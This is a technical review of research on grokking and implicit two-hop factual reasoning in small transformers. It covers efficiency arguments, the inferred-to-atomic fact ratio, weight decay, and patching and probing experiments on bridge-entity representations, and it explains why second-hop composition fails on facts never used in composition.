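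For test accuracy to rise late, one circuit must generalize, be more efficient than the memorizing circuit, and be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one with the right answers for all data and a memorizing one with the right answers for the training data only. Training could change only the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. Test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were learned at the same speed. The simulation shows that the three conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

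Wang and colleagues apply the argument to stored facts, in four premises. The first two are that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the training data, and that the model learns the memorizing one first. The bridge entity's growing influence on the answer during grokking supports both premises. Wang and colleagues do not explain why memorization comes first, and Varma and colleagues list why general circuits form slowly as an open puzzle.

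The third premise is that the generalizing circuit has fewer facts to store, and the fourth is that weight decay and the optimizer's bias favor the more efficient circuit. If all four premises hold, the model should move from memorizing to generalizing during long training, and sooner when the difference in efficiency between the circuits is larger.

### Counting the facts

The memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact and every inferred fact in the training data, which comes to 40,000 + 38,000φ facts with the usual graph. The generalizing circuit stores the 40,000 atomic facts and a second copy of those used as second hops in training. These are at most the 38,000 ID facts, so the total is at most 78,000. Wang and colleagues use a slightly looser limit of twice the number of atomic facts, or 80,000.

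| φ | Inferred facts in training | Memorizing circuit | Generalizing circuit, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 78,000 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

The generalizing circuit is already close to its maximum size at the lower ratios. At φ = 7.2, only about 30 of the 38,000 ID facts are expected never to appear as a second hop. The generalizing circuit's advantage therefore grows almost entirely because the memorizing circuit has to store 38,000 more facts each time φ rises by one.

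The number of facts a circuit stores is only a proxy for its complexity. Wang and colleagues justify the proxy by arguing that the rest of the circuit matters little once there are many facts. But Varma and colleagues define efficiency in terms of parameter norm, which Wang and colleagues do not compare. Some facts may also need more parameter norm to store than others, since a memorized inference links three symbols to the answer and an atomic fact links two.

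The count also never favors memorization, whatever the ratio. Each inferred fact in training adds one fact to the memorizing circuit and at most one second-hop fact to the generalizing circuit. If only the number of stored facts mattered, training would eventually favor generalization even at a very low φ. A minimum ratio, if there is one, must come from something the count leaves out, such as what the generalizing circuit needs to carry the bridge from one lookup to the next.

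### More inferred facts, faster generalization

If this argument is right, a higher φ should shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues trained composition models at several values of φ, and accuracy on held-out II queries rose sooner at higher values. Comparison models showed the same pattern at values from 3.6 to 12.6. The composition models' OOD accuracy stayed at zero throughout.

At φ = 18, the composition model reached 96.7% on held-out II queries before its training accuracy had levelled off. This took at most 25,000 steps, since training accuracy levelled off within that time at every ratio. At φ = 7.2, the model needed about 700,000 steps to come close to 100%. Between these two ratios, the advantage in the table slightly more than doubles, while the training time falls by a factor of at least about 28, so the count predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

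φ might also matter for a simpler reason. A higher φ makes each ID fact appear as a second hop more often, which trains the upper layers more on the facts they have to store. This would help them learn the second lookup faster even if the memorizing circuit used no resources. The experiments on φ do not distinguish these explanations, because raising φ increases both the resources needed for memorization and the training on second-hop facts.

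*The Kinetics of Reasoning* gives partly independent evidence from a different task, in which a 12-layer model orders several entities by an attribute such as height. Its ratio divides by all atomic facts, so its settings of 3.6, 7.2 and 12.6 correspond to φ = 4, 8 and 14 here. As the ratio rose, the step at which accuracy reached half of its final level fell from 86,000 to 66,000 to 55,000 for three entities, and from 200,000 to 183,000 to 118,000 for five. These models seem to have been trained to write out the attribute values before answering, since a model that had to answer directly reached a final accuracy of only 18% on three entities. The benefit of a higher ratio is therefore not specific to implicit reasoning, though it was much smaller in this task.

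### Does the skill need grokking at all?

At φ = 18, Wang and colleagues' model generalized before it had finished fitting the training data. This contradicts a literal reading of their abstract, which says that transformers can learn implicit reasoning "but only through grokking". They acknowledge in the paper that a very large φ reduces the need for extended training, and elsewhere they make the weaker claim that transformers acquire the skill "robustly" only through grokking.

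The efficiency argument can accommodate this case. Memorizing 724,000 facts takes a model longer, and Wang and colleagues found that fitting the training data took more steps at higher ratios. The memorizing circuit then loses its head start, and the simulation of Varma and colleagues showed no delay without one. But in this case the general circuit may form because it is the quicker way to get the training examples right, since the model has no finished memorizing circuit to replace with a more efficient one.

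This speed requires a great deal of data. At φ = 18, the training data leaves hardly any II queries for the model to infer, while at φ = 7.2 it leaves most of them, and the model needs long training to work them out. Long training can thus make up for missing inferred facts, at least within the range Wang and colleagues tested.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a looped transformer in 2026. They set φ to 18 and added training inferences in which each tested OOD fact appeared once as a first hop and once as a second hop, paired with an ID fact. By 300,000 steps, every correct answer to an OO query went through the bridge. Without these extra examples, the model took about a million steps to stabilize. He and colleagues conclude that with enough inferred facts, training can stop once the model has fitted its data, without hurting performance. But the extra inferences make the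 OOD facts much more like ID facts, so this is evidence about how much practice a fact needs, not about systematic generalization.

### Data distribution or data size

In earlier accounts of grokking, including that of Varma and colleagues, the amount of training data is central. On this view, a network memorizes below a critical data size and generalizes above it, and more data beyond that point makes it generalize sooner.

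Varma and colleagues derive the critical training set size from efficiency. A memorizing circuit has to grow with nearly every new example, while a general circuit already gives the right answer and doesn't need to change. They tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They made some networks memorize by training them on random answers, and those networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits as the data grew. In networks that had learned the general method, the norm stayed the same. They also took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to near zero, which they call ungrokking. This size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as their theory predicts.

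In the ratio experiments, a higher φ also meant a larger training set, so size could have explained the results. Wang and colleagues therefore kept φ at 9.0 and changed the number of entities, which changes the number of atomic and inferred facts in proportion. Measured in passes through the data, the gap between fitting the training data and answering held-out queries stayed about the same, and OOD accuracy stayed at zero. They found the same at other ratios and concluded that a critical data distribution, rather than a critical data size, may decide whether and how a model groks.

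This fits the count, because adding entities increases the number of facts in both circuits by the same proportion. With φ = 9.0, the memorizing circuit stores 4.9 times as many facts as the generalizing circuit, whether there are 2,000 entities or 20,000. A model with more entities does take longer to generalize when training is measured in steps rather than passes through the data, because one pass through ten times as much data takes ten times as many steps. It also needs more steps to memorize, and the relative delay stays constant.

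The correction to the earlier accounts changes their prediction only when the data grow by adding facts that must be stored, as much real text presumably does. In modular addition, one rule determines every new equation, so a general circuit can handle it without storing anything more. In the knowledge graph, each new entity brings 20 random atomic facts that any circuit must store, and only the inferred facts need no extra storage. For a fixed set of entities, more training data means more inferred facts per atomic fact, so the earlier and corrected accounts make the same prediction.

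The word "critical" also suggests a threshold, but Wang and colleagues' experiments show only a change in speed and don't locate a ratio at which generalization stops. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) defines the ratio separately for each relation, so a model could generalize for relations with many inferred facts and fail for others. It puts the threshold at around 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for faster circuits, but says these values are approximate and depend on the architecture. They are also the lowest and highest ratios in the settings Wang and colleagues describe, so they may reflect the ratios people have tried more than the actual limit. Generalization does fail at φ = 0. When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop examples from training, their model could not answer II queries either.

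Other properties of the distribution besides the ratio probably matter too. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment on four-hop queries that varied the number of possible relations in the first two hops from 1 to 20. With one possible relation in each of these hops, GPT-2 models learned the task from the base amount of data. The amount they needed to reach 80% accuracy grew rapidly with the number of relations. The paper attributes this growth to the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts.

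This agrees with Wang and colleagues that size alone explains little, but it only partly fits their fixed-ratio result. Their graphs always have 200 relations, so adding entities at a fixed φ gives the model more examples of each pair of relations. If pairs of relations were the bottleneck, the delay should have shortened, but it did not. One possible reason is that two hops allow only 40,000 pairs of relations, so each pair has nearly seven training examples even at φ = 7.2. Four hops with 20 relations each allow 160,000 combinations.

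### Weight decay

If weight decay drives the change of circuit, stronger weight decay should make the change happen sooner. Wang and colleagues confirmed this with 2,000 entities and φ = 9.0. Their model generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay.

Stronger weight decay helps only up to a point, because too much eventually prevents a network from learning anything. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with about 12,000 parameters was trained on addition modulo 10 at four settings of weight decay. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Wang and colleagues use 0.1 in their standard model, but the best value may differ between networks.

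The evidence on parameter norm is mixed, and it comes from arithmetic and other tasks without stored facts. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the norm in 20 training configurations, 14 of which showed a clear delay. As the efficiency argument predicts, the norm in all 14 was lower when the network generalized than when it had memorized its data (median ratio 0.42), and networks whose norm shrank faster generalized sooner.

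Grokking without weight decay is evidence against this explanation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm kept increasing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that late generalization can persist without weight decay in a simplified statistical model. Power and colleagues also used no weight decay in their division run.

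Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent is biased toward general circuits even without weight decay, and that how fast a model switches to one depends on both effects. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still happens. Wang and colleagues include the same bias in their fourth premise. Adding this bias makes the explanation harder to refute, because a rising weight norm no longer counts against it unless someone specifies what the optimizer favors instead of a small norm.

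### Larger models and longer names

Wang and colleagues found that larger models generalize in fewer steps at φ = 5.4, 9.0 and 18. The efficiency argument doesn't predict this, since the number of facts in each circuit doesn't depend on model size.

Larger models do not always benefit from longer training. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, a different group, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), trained models of many sizes on knowledge graphs, including a real one with 14,505 entities and 310,116 facts. The models had to pick out missing facts that followed from the others, with ten options for each question. Both the best result and the size of the smallest model that could reach it depended on the data. Larger models could match this result, often in fewer steps, but could overfit if training went on too long. Prolonged training could therefore undo generalization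 in these experiments, whereas in grokking it produces generalization. The tasks differ, however, because these models never saw queries written as a chain of two relations.

Giving entities two-token names delays generalization, whereas making the model larger speeds it up. At φ = 12.6, Wang and colleagues varied how many entities shared each first or last name. The more entities shared a name, the later the model generalized, though it always did so in the end. They suggest that sharing names makes the model smaller in effect, because its vocabulary has fewer tokens. When 40 entities share each name, 50 first names and 50 last names replace 2,000 separate entity tokens, leaving the model far fewer token vectors to store information about individual entities.

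### Testing the argument on facts

Most later work on stored facts uses the efficiency argument without testing it. He and colleagues cite it as their reason for choosing φ = 18. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) comes closer to a test. Zhang and Chen trained a standard eight-layer transformer and two looped models for 3,000 passes on the two-graph data of Fu and colleagues, where φ = 2. None of the models ever got more than 32% of held-out ID queries right. This fits the idea that the ratio matters, but the models were also much narrower than Wang and colleagues' model, with hidden states of 256 numbers instead of 768.

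Zhang and Chen then built looped models that pass the bridge to the second round of layers in the same form as a name entering the model. One version, trained to predict only the answer, learned to answer nearly all OOD queries and kept doing so. They then trained it to predict every token of each sentence, as language models normally do. In four of six runs, OOD accuracy rose to between 89% and 98%, then fell as training continued on the same data.

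A looped model needs only one copy of each atomic fact, so a general solution would store 10,000 facts here, against 20,000 for full memorization. Surprisingly, then, the model partly lost the general solution after finding it. The same model kept its accuracy when it had to predict only the answer, so the training objective must be part of the cause. Zhang and Chen also removed the parts of the training signal that came from chance features of the training set. This raised the average peak accuracy from 78% to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterward. They trace the decline to the second hop, which deteriorated while the model could still recall both facts separately.

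## When the bridge entity found by the first hop can be used

Early in grokking, the model already identifies the bridge entity of a two-hop query but makes almost no use of it. For the query (Ada, boss, sister), a researcher can recover the bridge entity, "Ben", from S[5, r1], the layer-5 state at the first relation. But layers 6 to 8 cannot yet look up Ben's sister from that state, so the model answers "Cora" only if that exact query was in its training data.

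### Readable but not usable, and the reverse

Ye and colleagues measured readability in two ways. In immediate probing, they applied the logit lens directly to S[5, r1]. In full-run probing, they copied the state to the same place in a randomly chosen query, let the remaining layers process it, and read off the token. This tests whether the network itself can turn the state into the right name. They also separated bridges by whether an ID or an OOD fact produced them. Ben comes from an ID fact in (Ada, boss, sister) but from an OOD fact in (Eli, boss, sister). The table gives the percentage of cases in which they recovered the right bridge.

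| Bridge comes from | Probing method | Memorization | After learning II queries | After learning OI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID fact | Immediate | 92.1 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| OOD fact | Immediate | 67.7 | 81.3 | 99.8 |
| ID fact | Full-run | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| OOD fact | Full-run | 83.7 | 98.6 | 99.7 |

Most bridge entities from in-distribution facts were already readable during memorization, when the model still failed on almost every new two-hop query. Ye and colleagues conclude that readability cannot explain when the model starts to combine facts.

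They also claim that bridges from ID and OOD facts are about equally readable in the middle stage, when the model can answer II queries but not OI queries. Full-run probing supports this, but immediate probing shows a gap of 17.5 percentage points. By that measure, bridges from OOD facts become more readable as the model gets closer to answering OI queries. Some of these states are probably unfinished at layer 5 and completed by layers 6 to 8. But the model still fails on OI queries in the middle stage, even though the upper layers already turn 98.6% of these states into the right name at the position of r1.

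Fu and colleagues found a starker case in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice. After the first run, the model gave the right bridge a probability of 1.000 on both ID and OOD queries, yet it answered only 71.1% of the ID queries and 8.3% of the OOD queries correctly. The bridge state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that represents the same entity when its name enters the model as a token (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Replacing the bridge state with the average of the two vectors, without any further training, raised both accuracies to nearly 100%. The model had identified the right bridge and could recall the second fact, but the second run could not reliably use the bridge in the form the first run produced.

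A model can also use a bridge that it doesn't represent in a readable form. Ye and colleagues trained a model on II queries and OOD atomic facts, but no ID atomic facts. At first, the model could complete some of the missing facts, such as (Ada, boss, Ben), so it must have represented those bridges in a readable form. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on new II queries kept rising.

This makes sense because answering a two-hop query doesn't require naming the bridge. If several pairs of a person and a relation all lead to Ben, they all give the same answer when "sister" follows, and the same is true for "doctor". A model can learn from this to give the pairs a common internal code. The two-hop queries don't require that code to resemble the output vector for "Ben". A probe trained to recover the name might still find it, since this experiment shows only that the model's own output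 layer no longer does.

### Moving a bridge into another query

Being able to read out the bridge entity's name is only weak evidence that the model uses it, so Ye and colleagues tested use directly with cross-query patching, the strict form of patching that also helped to locate the bridge in the circuit. Suppose query A is (Ada, boss, sister), with Ben as the bridge and Cora as the answer. Query B is (Emma, neighbor, doctor). Emma's neighbor is Finn, and Finn's doctor is Ivo. The model also knows that Ben's doctor is Hana and has used that fact as a second hop in training.

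The researcher moves S[5, r1] from query A into query B. If the model answers "Hana", it has applied query B's second relation to query A's bridge entity, Ben. If it still answers "Ivo", the new state had no effect. Any other answer means the state disrupted the computation but did not serve as Ben.

The word "sister" comes after "boss", so the transferred state contains no information about it. If the model answers "Hana", it must have done a new lookup.

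The patches began to work only after memorization. Bridges from ID facts worked in other queries once the model had learned II queries. Bridges from OOD facts also worked after the model had learned OI queries, but Ye and colleagues did not test them at earlier stages, so their experiment does not show when they became usable.

Zhang and colleagues tracked this throughout training with a different test, same-entity patching. They kept the query the same and replaced the bridge state with another state for the same bridge. For example, in the training query (Ada, boss, sister), they might replace the state from "Ada, boss" with one from "Gus, coach", if Ben is both Ada's boss and Gus's coach. If the model still answers "Cora", the upper layers can use either state.

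The answer could also stay the same because the model ignores that position, so Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the state there as a control. Accuracy dropped, which showed that the model needed the state. Early in training, the state at "sister" might already hold a memorized answer, so they replaced it with the state from another query whose answer was not Cora, presumably one with the same second relation. The model then had to use the bridge to answer "Cora".

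Early in training, few replacements worked, whether the new state came from an ID or an OOD fact. Replacements from ID facts began to succeed as accuracy on II queries rose. Much later, replacements from OOD facts began to succeed as accuracy on OI queries rose. Cross-query patching tests whether a bridge state works with a second relation from another query, while same-entity patching tests whether the states that different facts produce for one entity are interchangeable.

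### Clustering scores and the three phases

Ye and colleagues also measured directly how similar the states for each bridge are. For a bridge b, they collected S[5, r1] from queries whose first hop is an ID fact leading to b. The average of these states is the centroid, written c(b) here. They defined two scores:

- ID Cohesion(b) = the average of cos(s, c(b)) over all states s for b that come from ID facts
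- OOD Alignment(b) = the average of cos(s, c(b)) over all states s for b that come from OOD facts

They then averaged each score over all bridges. A high ID Cohesion score means the states from ID facts point in nearly the same direction. A high OOD Alignment score means the states from OOD facts point in nearly the same direction as the states from ID facts.

The levels of the two scores cannot be compared directly, because the centroid includes the ID states. In the usual graph, about 19 ID facts lead to each entity. Even if their states pointed in random directions, each would have a similarity of about 1/√19, or 0.23, with the centroid, whereas a random state from an OOD fact would have a similarity of about 0. The time at which each score rises is more informative.

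The scores and accuracies rise in three phases:

1. **Memorization.** The model fits the atomic facts and the two-hop training queries. It answers few new queries, and its states for the same bridge are scattered.
2. **II generalization.** The model begins to answer II queries that it has not seen, and ID Cohesion rises.
3. **OI generalization.** The model begins to answer queries whose first hop is an OOD fact, and OOD Alignment rises. This phase is slower than the second one.

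Zhang et al. found the same order in their model, whose final accuracy was over 80% on OI queries and close to 100% on II queries. Accuracy on IO and OO queries did not follow in either study. He et al. also describe a separate, later stage in looped transformers, in which the bridge entities of OOD queries become readable.

### Why the first hop extends to OOD facts

A model in the third phase can answer (Eli, boss, sister) even though no training query combines (Eli, boss, Ben) with a second fact. This is possible because the causal mask makes the state at "boss" the same in the atomic fact and in the two-hop query. Training on the atomic fact therefore also shapes the state that layers 6 to 8 read in the query.

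The upper layers have already learned the second hop, because several training queries used the fact that Ben's sister is Cora as their second hop, each starting from a person and relation that lead to Ben. The model can answer the new query once the state from "Eli, boss" is similar enough to the states from those queries.

Training on the atomic fact alone does not guarantee this resemblance, because it only requires the model to output "Ben" after layer 8, and quite different states at layer 5 could lead to that output. States from ID facts must both produce the name in an atomic fact and support the second lookup in two-hop queries. This ties the form that produces the name to the form that the upper layers can use. Ye and colleagues argue that frequent exposure to atomic facts then draws the states from OOD facts into the same cluster.

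They did not establish why the states move together. One possible reason, based on the efficiency argument, is that weight decay would favor layers that handle one form of "Ben" over layers that handle two.

### Removing and rebalancing the atomic facts

Ye and colleagues tested this explanation by changing which atomic facts the model trained on. All the models in the table also trained on II queries.

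| Atomic facts in training | New II queries | OI queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | No test possible |
| ID only | Learned much sooner | No test possible |
| OOD only | Learned | Accuracy near chance |
| 80% ID, 20% OOD | Learned | Learned |
| 50% ID, 50% OOD | Learned | Accuracy stayed low |
| 30% ID, 70% OOD | Learned | Accuracy stayed low |

A model trained only on two-hop queries can thus learn to answer new II queries without ever seeing the underlying facts on their own. Adding ID atomic facts to the training data speeds this up, and Ye and colleagues attribute the speedup to the shared state at r1. Atomic training confines this state to a region from which the model can produce the bridge's name, so the model has fewer forms to search through when it learns to combine facts.

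Another experiment supports this. Ye and colleagues removed only some of the ID atomic facts, but kept the two-hop queries built from them. If (Ada, boss, Ben) was missing, for example, the model still trained on queries about Ada's boss and on other atomic facts that lead to Ben. It learned to complete the missing fact at about the same time as it learned to answer new II queries. The model had thus learned who Ada's boss was from the two-hop queries, and it could output his name because the other atomic facts had tied the bridge's internal form to the name "Ben". When the researchers removed all the ID atomic facts, as in the earlier experiment, the model soon lost this ability.

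Training on the same data, with OOD atomic facts and II queries but no ID atomic facts, also produced the failure on OI queries. This suggests that from (Eli, boss, Ben), the model learned a state that produces the name "Ben", while from the two-hop queries, it learned an internal form for the same person that doesn't produce the name. Very little in the data connects the two, so the upper layers would be unable to use the state from "Eli, boss".

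The results for different splits are harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues kept the total number of atomic facts constant and moved facts from the ID set to the OOD set. At 80:20, about 16 ID facts and 4 OOD facts lead to each entity, compared with 10 of each at 50:50. They conclude that ID facts have to dominate for the states from OOD facts to join the cluster. OOD Alignment stayed low in the two failed runs, which is consistent with their conclusion.

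But the number of two-hop training queries fell along with the number of ID facts, because they kept φ constant. The value of φ is also unclear. In the usual graph with a 30% ID share, an ID fact has on average only 6 possible ID second hops, so they must have used a different graph or a φ below their usual 7.2. Since a lower φ slows generalization, and models generalize to OI queries last even under good conditions, the failed runs might have needed more training. The experiments show that the split matters, but they do not locate a threshold between 80% and 50%.

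### Why clustering is necessary but not sufficient

To answer a new II query, the model needs its states for the same bridge entity to be somewhat consistent. If (Ada, boss, sister) was not in the training data, the upper layers could only have learned that Ben's sister is Cora from queries that reach Ben in other ways. They can apply this fact to Ada's boss only if the state from "Ada, boss" resembles the states from those queries in whatever respect the upper layers depend on.

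Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of whether the upper layers can use a state. It compares whole vectors of 768 numbers, but the upper layers may use only part of the information in them, so two states with modest similarity could still work equally well. Ye and colleagues also did not deliberately scatter a cluster to test whether accuracy fell, so the evidence that high similarity is itself necessary comes mostly from the timing.

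There is better evidence that clustering is not sufficient and that a model also has to learn the second lookup. In the small models, ID Cohesion and accuracy on II queries rise together, as they would if clustering were sufficient. But when Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same two-hop data, its ID Cohesion levelled off early while its accuracy on II queries rose only gradually. They found the same delay in the smaller model when they trained it on three-hop queries. In both cases, the model had consistent states for its bridge entities before it had learned to use them.

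By the third phase, the model has learned the second lookup for ID facts, so it lacks only a suitable bridge state for OI queries. OI accuracy should therefore follow OOD Alignment closely, and it does. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, both were unstable late in training but rose and fell together. Zhang and colleagues' same-entity patching results are consistent with this, since states from OOD facts became good substitutes when OI accuracy rose.

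### Whether success on OI queries is real generalization

Ye and colleagues call the success on OI queries "illusory". In their view, two-hop queries are meant to teach the model a general operation for finding a bridge, while atomic facts teach it only to name one entity after another. A model that had really generalized would apply facts learned from atomic training to two-hop queries. Their model succeeds because atomic and two-hop queries share a state at r1, and ID facts have already shaped that state. They say that the model "cheats" by reusing this structure, and that the causal mask and the training data produced the result by accident.

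There is some evidence that the ability is fragile. It disappears without ID atomic facts and depends on the split. When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on atomic facts to try to repair the second hop, OI accuracy ended at about 6% instead of over 80%.

An ability can depend on its training data and still be real. The model correctly answers thousands of queries that contain a fact it has never seen in a composition. It does so through the bridge entity, since bridge representations from OOD facts also worked when Ye and colleagues patched them into unrelated queries. Even II generalization relies on states for the same entity becoming alike, and Ye and colleagues do not call that illusory. If reusing a shared representation did not count as generalizing, it is hard to see what a transformer could do that would.

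Other researchers use milder terms. Zhang and colleagues say that models generalize reliably on II and OI queries, which slightly overstates an accuracy of just over 80%. Venuto and Venuto describe the result as partial generalization across distributions, caused by aligned representations. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the same paper, also names "cross-distribution generalization" as the final stage of learning in its abstract.

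The generalization seems real but limited to the first hop. Ye and colleagues are right that the model has not learned to use every known fact in both hops. It can use an OOD fact as the first hop because the atomic fact and the two-hop query begin with the same two tokens. The second hop has no such shared beginning, because the atomic fact starts with the bridge entity's name, while the query contains the bridge only as a hidden state.

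## Why the second hop fails on facts never used in composition

In the small example graph, Ben is Ada's boss and Dev is Ben's teacher. The first fact is ID and the second is OOD, so (Ada, boss, teacher) is an IO query. A fully trained model completes each fact correctly when tested separately. It also answers (Ada, boss, sister), which passes through Ben too. But it doesn't learn to answer "Dev" to (Ada, boss, teacher), even after very long training.

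The composition model of Wang and colleagues stayed at zero accuracy on OO queries for 2 million training steps. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 3.5 million steps, and it learned to answer most OI queries but stayed near chance on IO and OO queries. An OOD fact is therefore a problem only in the second hop.

The same pattern appears in longer chains. In the three-hop data of Ye and colleagues, seven types of query contain at least one OOD fact. Accuracy rose clearly for only one type, an OOD fact followed by two ID facts. The model failed whenever the second or third hop was OOD.

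The first hop works on OOD queries. Wang and colleagues found that the hidden state S[5, r1] encodes the bridge and S[5, r2] encodes the second relation, just as on ID queries. After layer 5, the model has both "Ben" and "teacher", but it fails to produce "Dev" in the remaining three layers.

### Why the fact has to be in the upper layers

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to where the model stores its facts. The query (Ada, boss, teacher) doesn't name Ben, so the model can't look up his teacher until its lower layers have identified him, at about layer 5.

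Each layer runs only once, so the model can't return to the lower layers for another fact. To look up Ben's teacher, it has to use facts stored in layers 6 to 8.

Whether the upper layers store a fact depends on the training data. Suppose training includes several queries that pass through Ben and end with his sister. A model that doesn't memorize each answer separately can get them right only if the upper layers link Ben and "sister" to Cora. No training query uses (Ben, teacher, Dev) as a second hop. This fact appears only in atomic form, with "Ben" as an input token, and the lower layers can complete it alone. According to Wang and colleagues, training gives the model no incentive to store a fact in the upper layers if the fact never appears as a second hop.

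The efficiency argument for grokking leads to the same prediction. A second copy of (Ben, teacher, Dev) would increase the weight norm without improving any training answer, so weight decay should discourage it. The lack of any training benefit would also explain why the failure persists over millions of steps. Once the model completes the atomic fact confidently, there is almost no error left to correct, and no training example tests whether the model can use the fact in a composition.

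The part of the argument about layer order follows from the architecture, given a circuit that finds the bridge at layer 5. The part about training is weaker, because a network might spread a fact over many layers even without the incentive that composition provides, for example to make its prediction more confident. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* estimates how many failures layer order alone could cause in that case. If a model spread its facts evenly over its layers, any two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so it should answer about half of all two-hop queries. The small models get almost no IO or OO queries right, which layer order can explain only if they complete nearly all atomic facts in the lower layers.

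### One OOD fact, layer by layer

The failure is easiest to see by comparing what happens at the token "teacher" in the atomic fact and in the two-hop query.

| Stage | Atomic fact (Ben, teacher) | Two-hop query (Ada, boss, teacher) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Ben" comes directly before "teacher" | No token for Ben |
| Layers 1 to 5 | Combine "Ben" with "teacher" and retrieve Dev | Retrieve Ben at the position of "boss" and keep "teacher" unchanged |
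| Layers 6 to 8 | Carry Dev to the output | Bring Ben to the position of "teacher", but have no link from Ben and "teacher" to Dev |

The lower layers contain the link between Ben and Dev that the two-hop query needs. But when they process "teacher", information about Ben has not yet reached that position. Attention in the upper layers brings it there after the lower layers have already run. A looped model would run the lower layers again once that information had arrived.

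When (Ben, teacher, Dev) is the first hop of a query, the model looks it up first, so the copy in the lower layers is enough.

The table simplifies what happens inside each group of layers. It is also an inference from the circuit, since neither the logit lens nor ordinary patching directly shows that the link from Ben to Dev is missing from layers 6 to 8.

### Withholding a fact from the second hop only

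Training queries use ID facts as both first and second hops but OOD facts as neither, so comparing the two groups can't show that second-hop use is what matters. Ye and colleagues separated the two roles by removing only the training queries in which certain ID facts were the second hop. For example, if Cora is Ben's sister, they might remove every query that ends with that fact but keep queries that start with it and go on to a fact about Cora.

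The model then failed on new II queries that needed one of these facts as the second hop. Other queries were unaffected, even when they used the same facts as first hops.

In the first version of this experiment, the model trained only on two-hop queries. It therefore never had to output "Cora" as Ben's sister, which could have caused the failure. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with all atomic facts added to the training data and got the same result. This second version is the better test because the model could learn the fact in atomic form and as a first hop, but still couldn't use it as a second hop.

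The order in which the model learns is further evidence that it needs second-hop practice. Ye and colleagues took a checkpoint from early in the II-generalization phase, when accuracy was around 50%, and grouped the test queries by how often their second fact had been a second hop in training. Accuracy was higher for facts that had appeared in this role more often. This looks like fact-by-fact storage, as Wang and colleagues' argument requires. However, a fact about Ben can be a second hop only in queries that lead to Ben, so facts about people with many incoming arrows tend to appear in this role more often. These people also serve as bridges more often, so part of the advantage could come from a better-learned bridge.

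These experiments show which training a fact needs, but not where the model stores it. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) studied storage by measuring how much models of different sizes can learn. The way capacity grew with size supported the hypothesis that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly. When the models wrote out their steps, the results suggested that they learned each fact only once. Supervised probes found no evidence of the duplicate facts inside the network, so the support for two copies is indirect.

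### What atomic training teaches the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the same failure to what the upper layers learn from atomic facts. When the model trains on (Ben, teacher, Dev), the state S[5, r] at the relation token already encodes Dev, so layers 6 to 8 only have to turn this state into the output "Dev". Zhang and colleagues call this mapping, as opposed to reasoning over the hidden state of an entity. An IO query requires the upper layers to combine the hidden state for Ben with "teacher" to find Dev, which they have never done with this fact.

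They tested this account by checking how simple the upper layers' computation is. For each layer, they fitted a linear function (a single matrix) to predict the final state at the relation token from the state at that layer, then measured its errors on held-out examples. For atomic facts, the prediction from layer 5 was nearly perfect.

The matrix is tested on held-out examples, and because the graph is random, it can't have learned who Ben's teacher is from facts about other people. If it predicts the final state for (Ben, teacher) correctly, then S[5, r] must already contain the answer, and the upper layers only change its form.

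For two-hop queries, the linear prediction from layer 5 was much worse and improved gradually over the following layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers need nonlinear operations to combine the bridge with the second relation, but the poor fit at layer 5 doesn't show what kind of computation those layers use. At layer 5, the state at the second relation encodes "teacher" but not Ben, because Ben is still encoded at the previous position. No function of that state alone, linear or nonlinear, could give the right answer.

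The attention-blocking experiment that helped locate the two hops gives clearer support. Only two-hop queries depended heavily on attention in layers 6 to 8, so the upper layers must fetch an entity from another position to answer a two-hop query but have almost no need to do so for an atomic fact.

Blocking layers 6 to 8 slightly lowered accuracy on atomic facts, so the upper layers may still help with a small share of them. Both experiments measure only what the upper layers do in response to an atomic query, so they can't rule out that these layers contain a fact that they don't use. To find out what is missing, Zhang and colleagues had to add something and see whether the failure went away.

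### Training layers 6 to 8 directly

The researchers started from the model trained for 3.5 million steps because its hidden states for the same bridge entity had become consistent by then. They collected S[5, r1] from its II training queries as the hidden form of each entity, and S[5, r2] as the hidden form of each relation. To teach the upper layers an OOD fact such as (Ben, teacher, Dev), they fed the hidden forms of Ben and "teacher" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output "Dev".

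Zhang and colleagues applied representation-based training to all the OOD facts over several rounds. Each round began with standard training on the original data to keep the model from losing its existing abilities. The representation-based training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour. Accuracy on both IO and OO queries rose substantially, though the paper reports the rise only as curves, without final figures.

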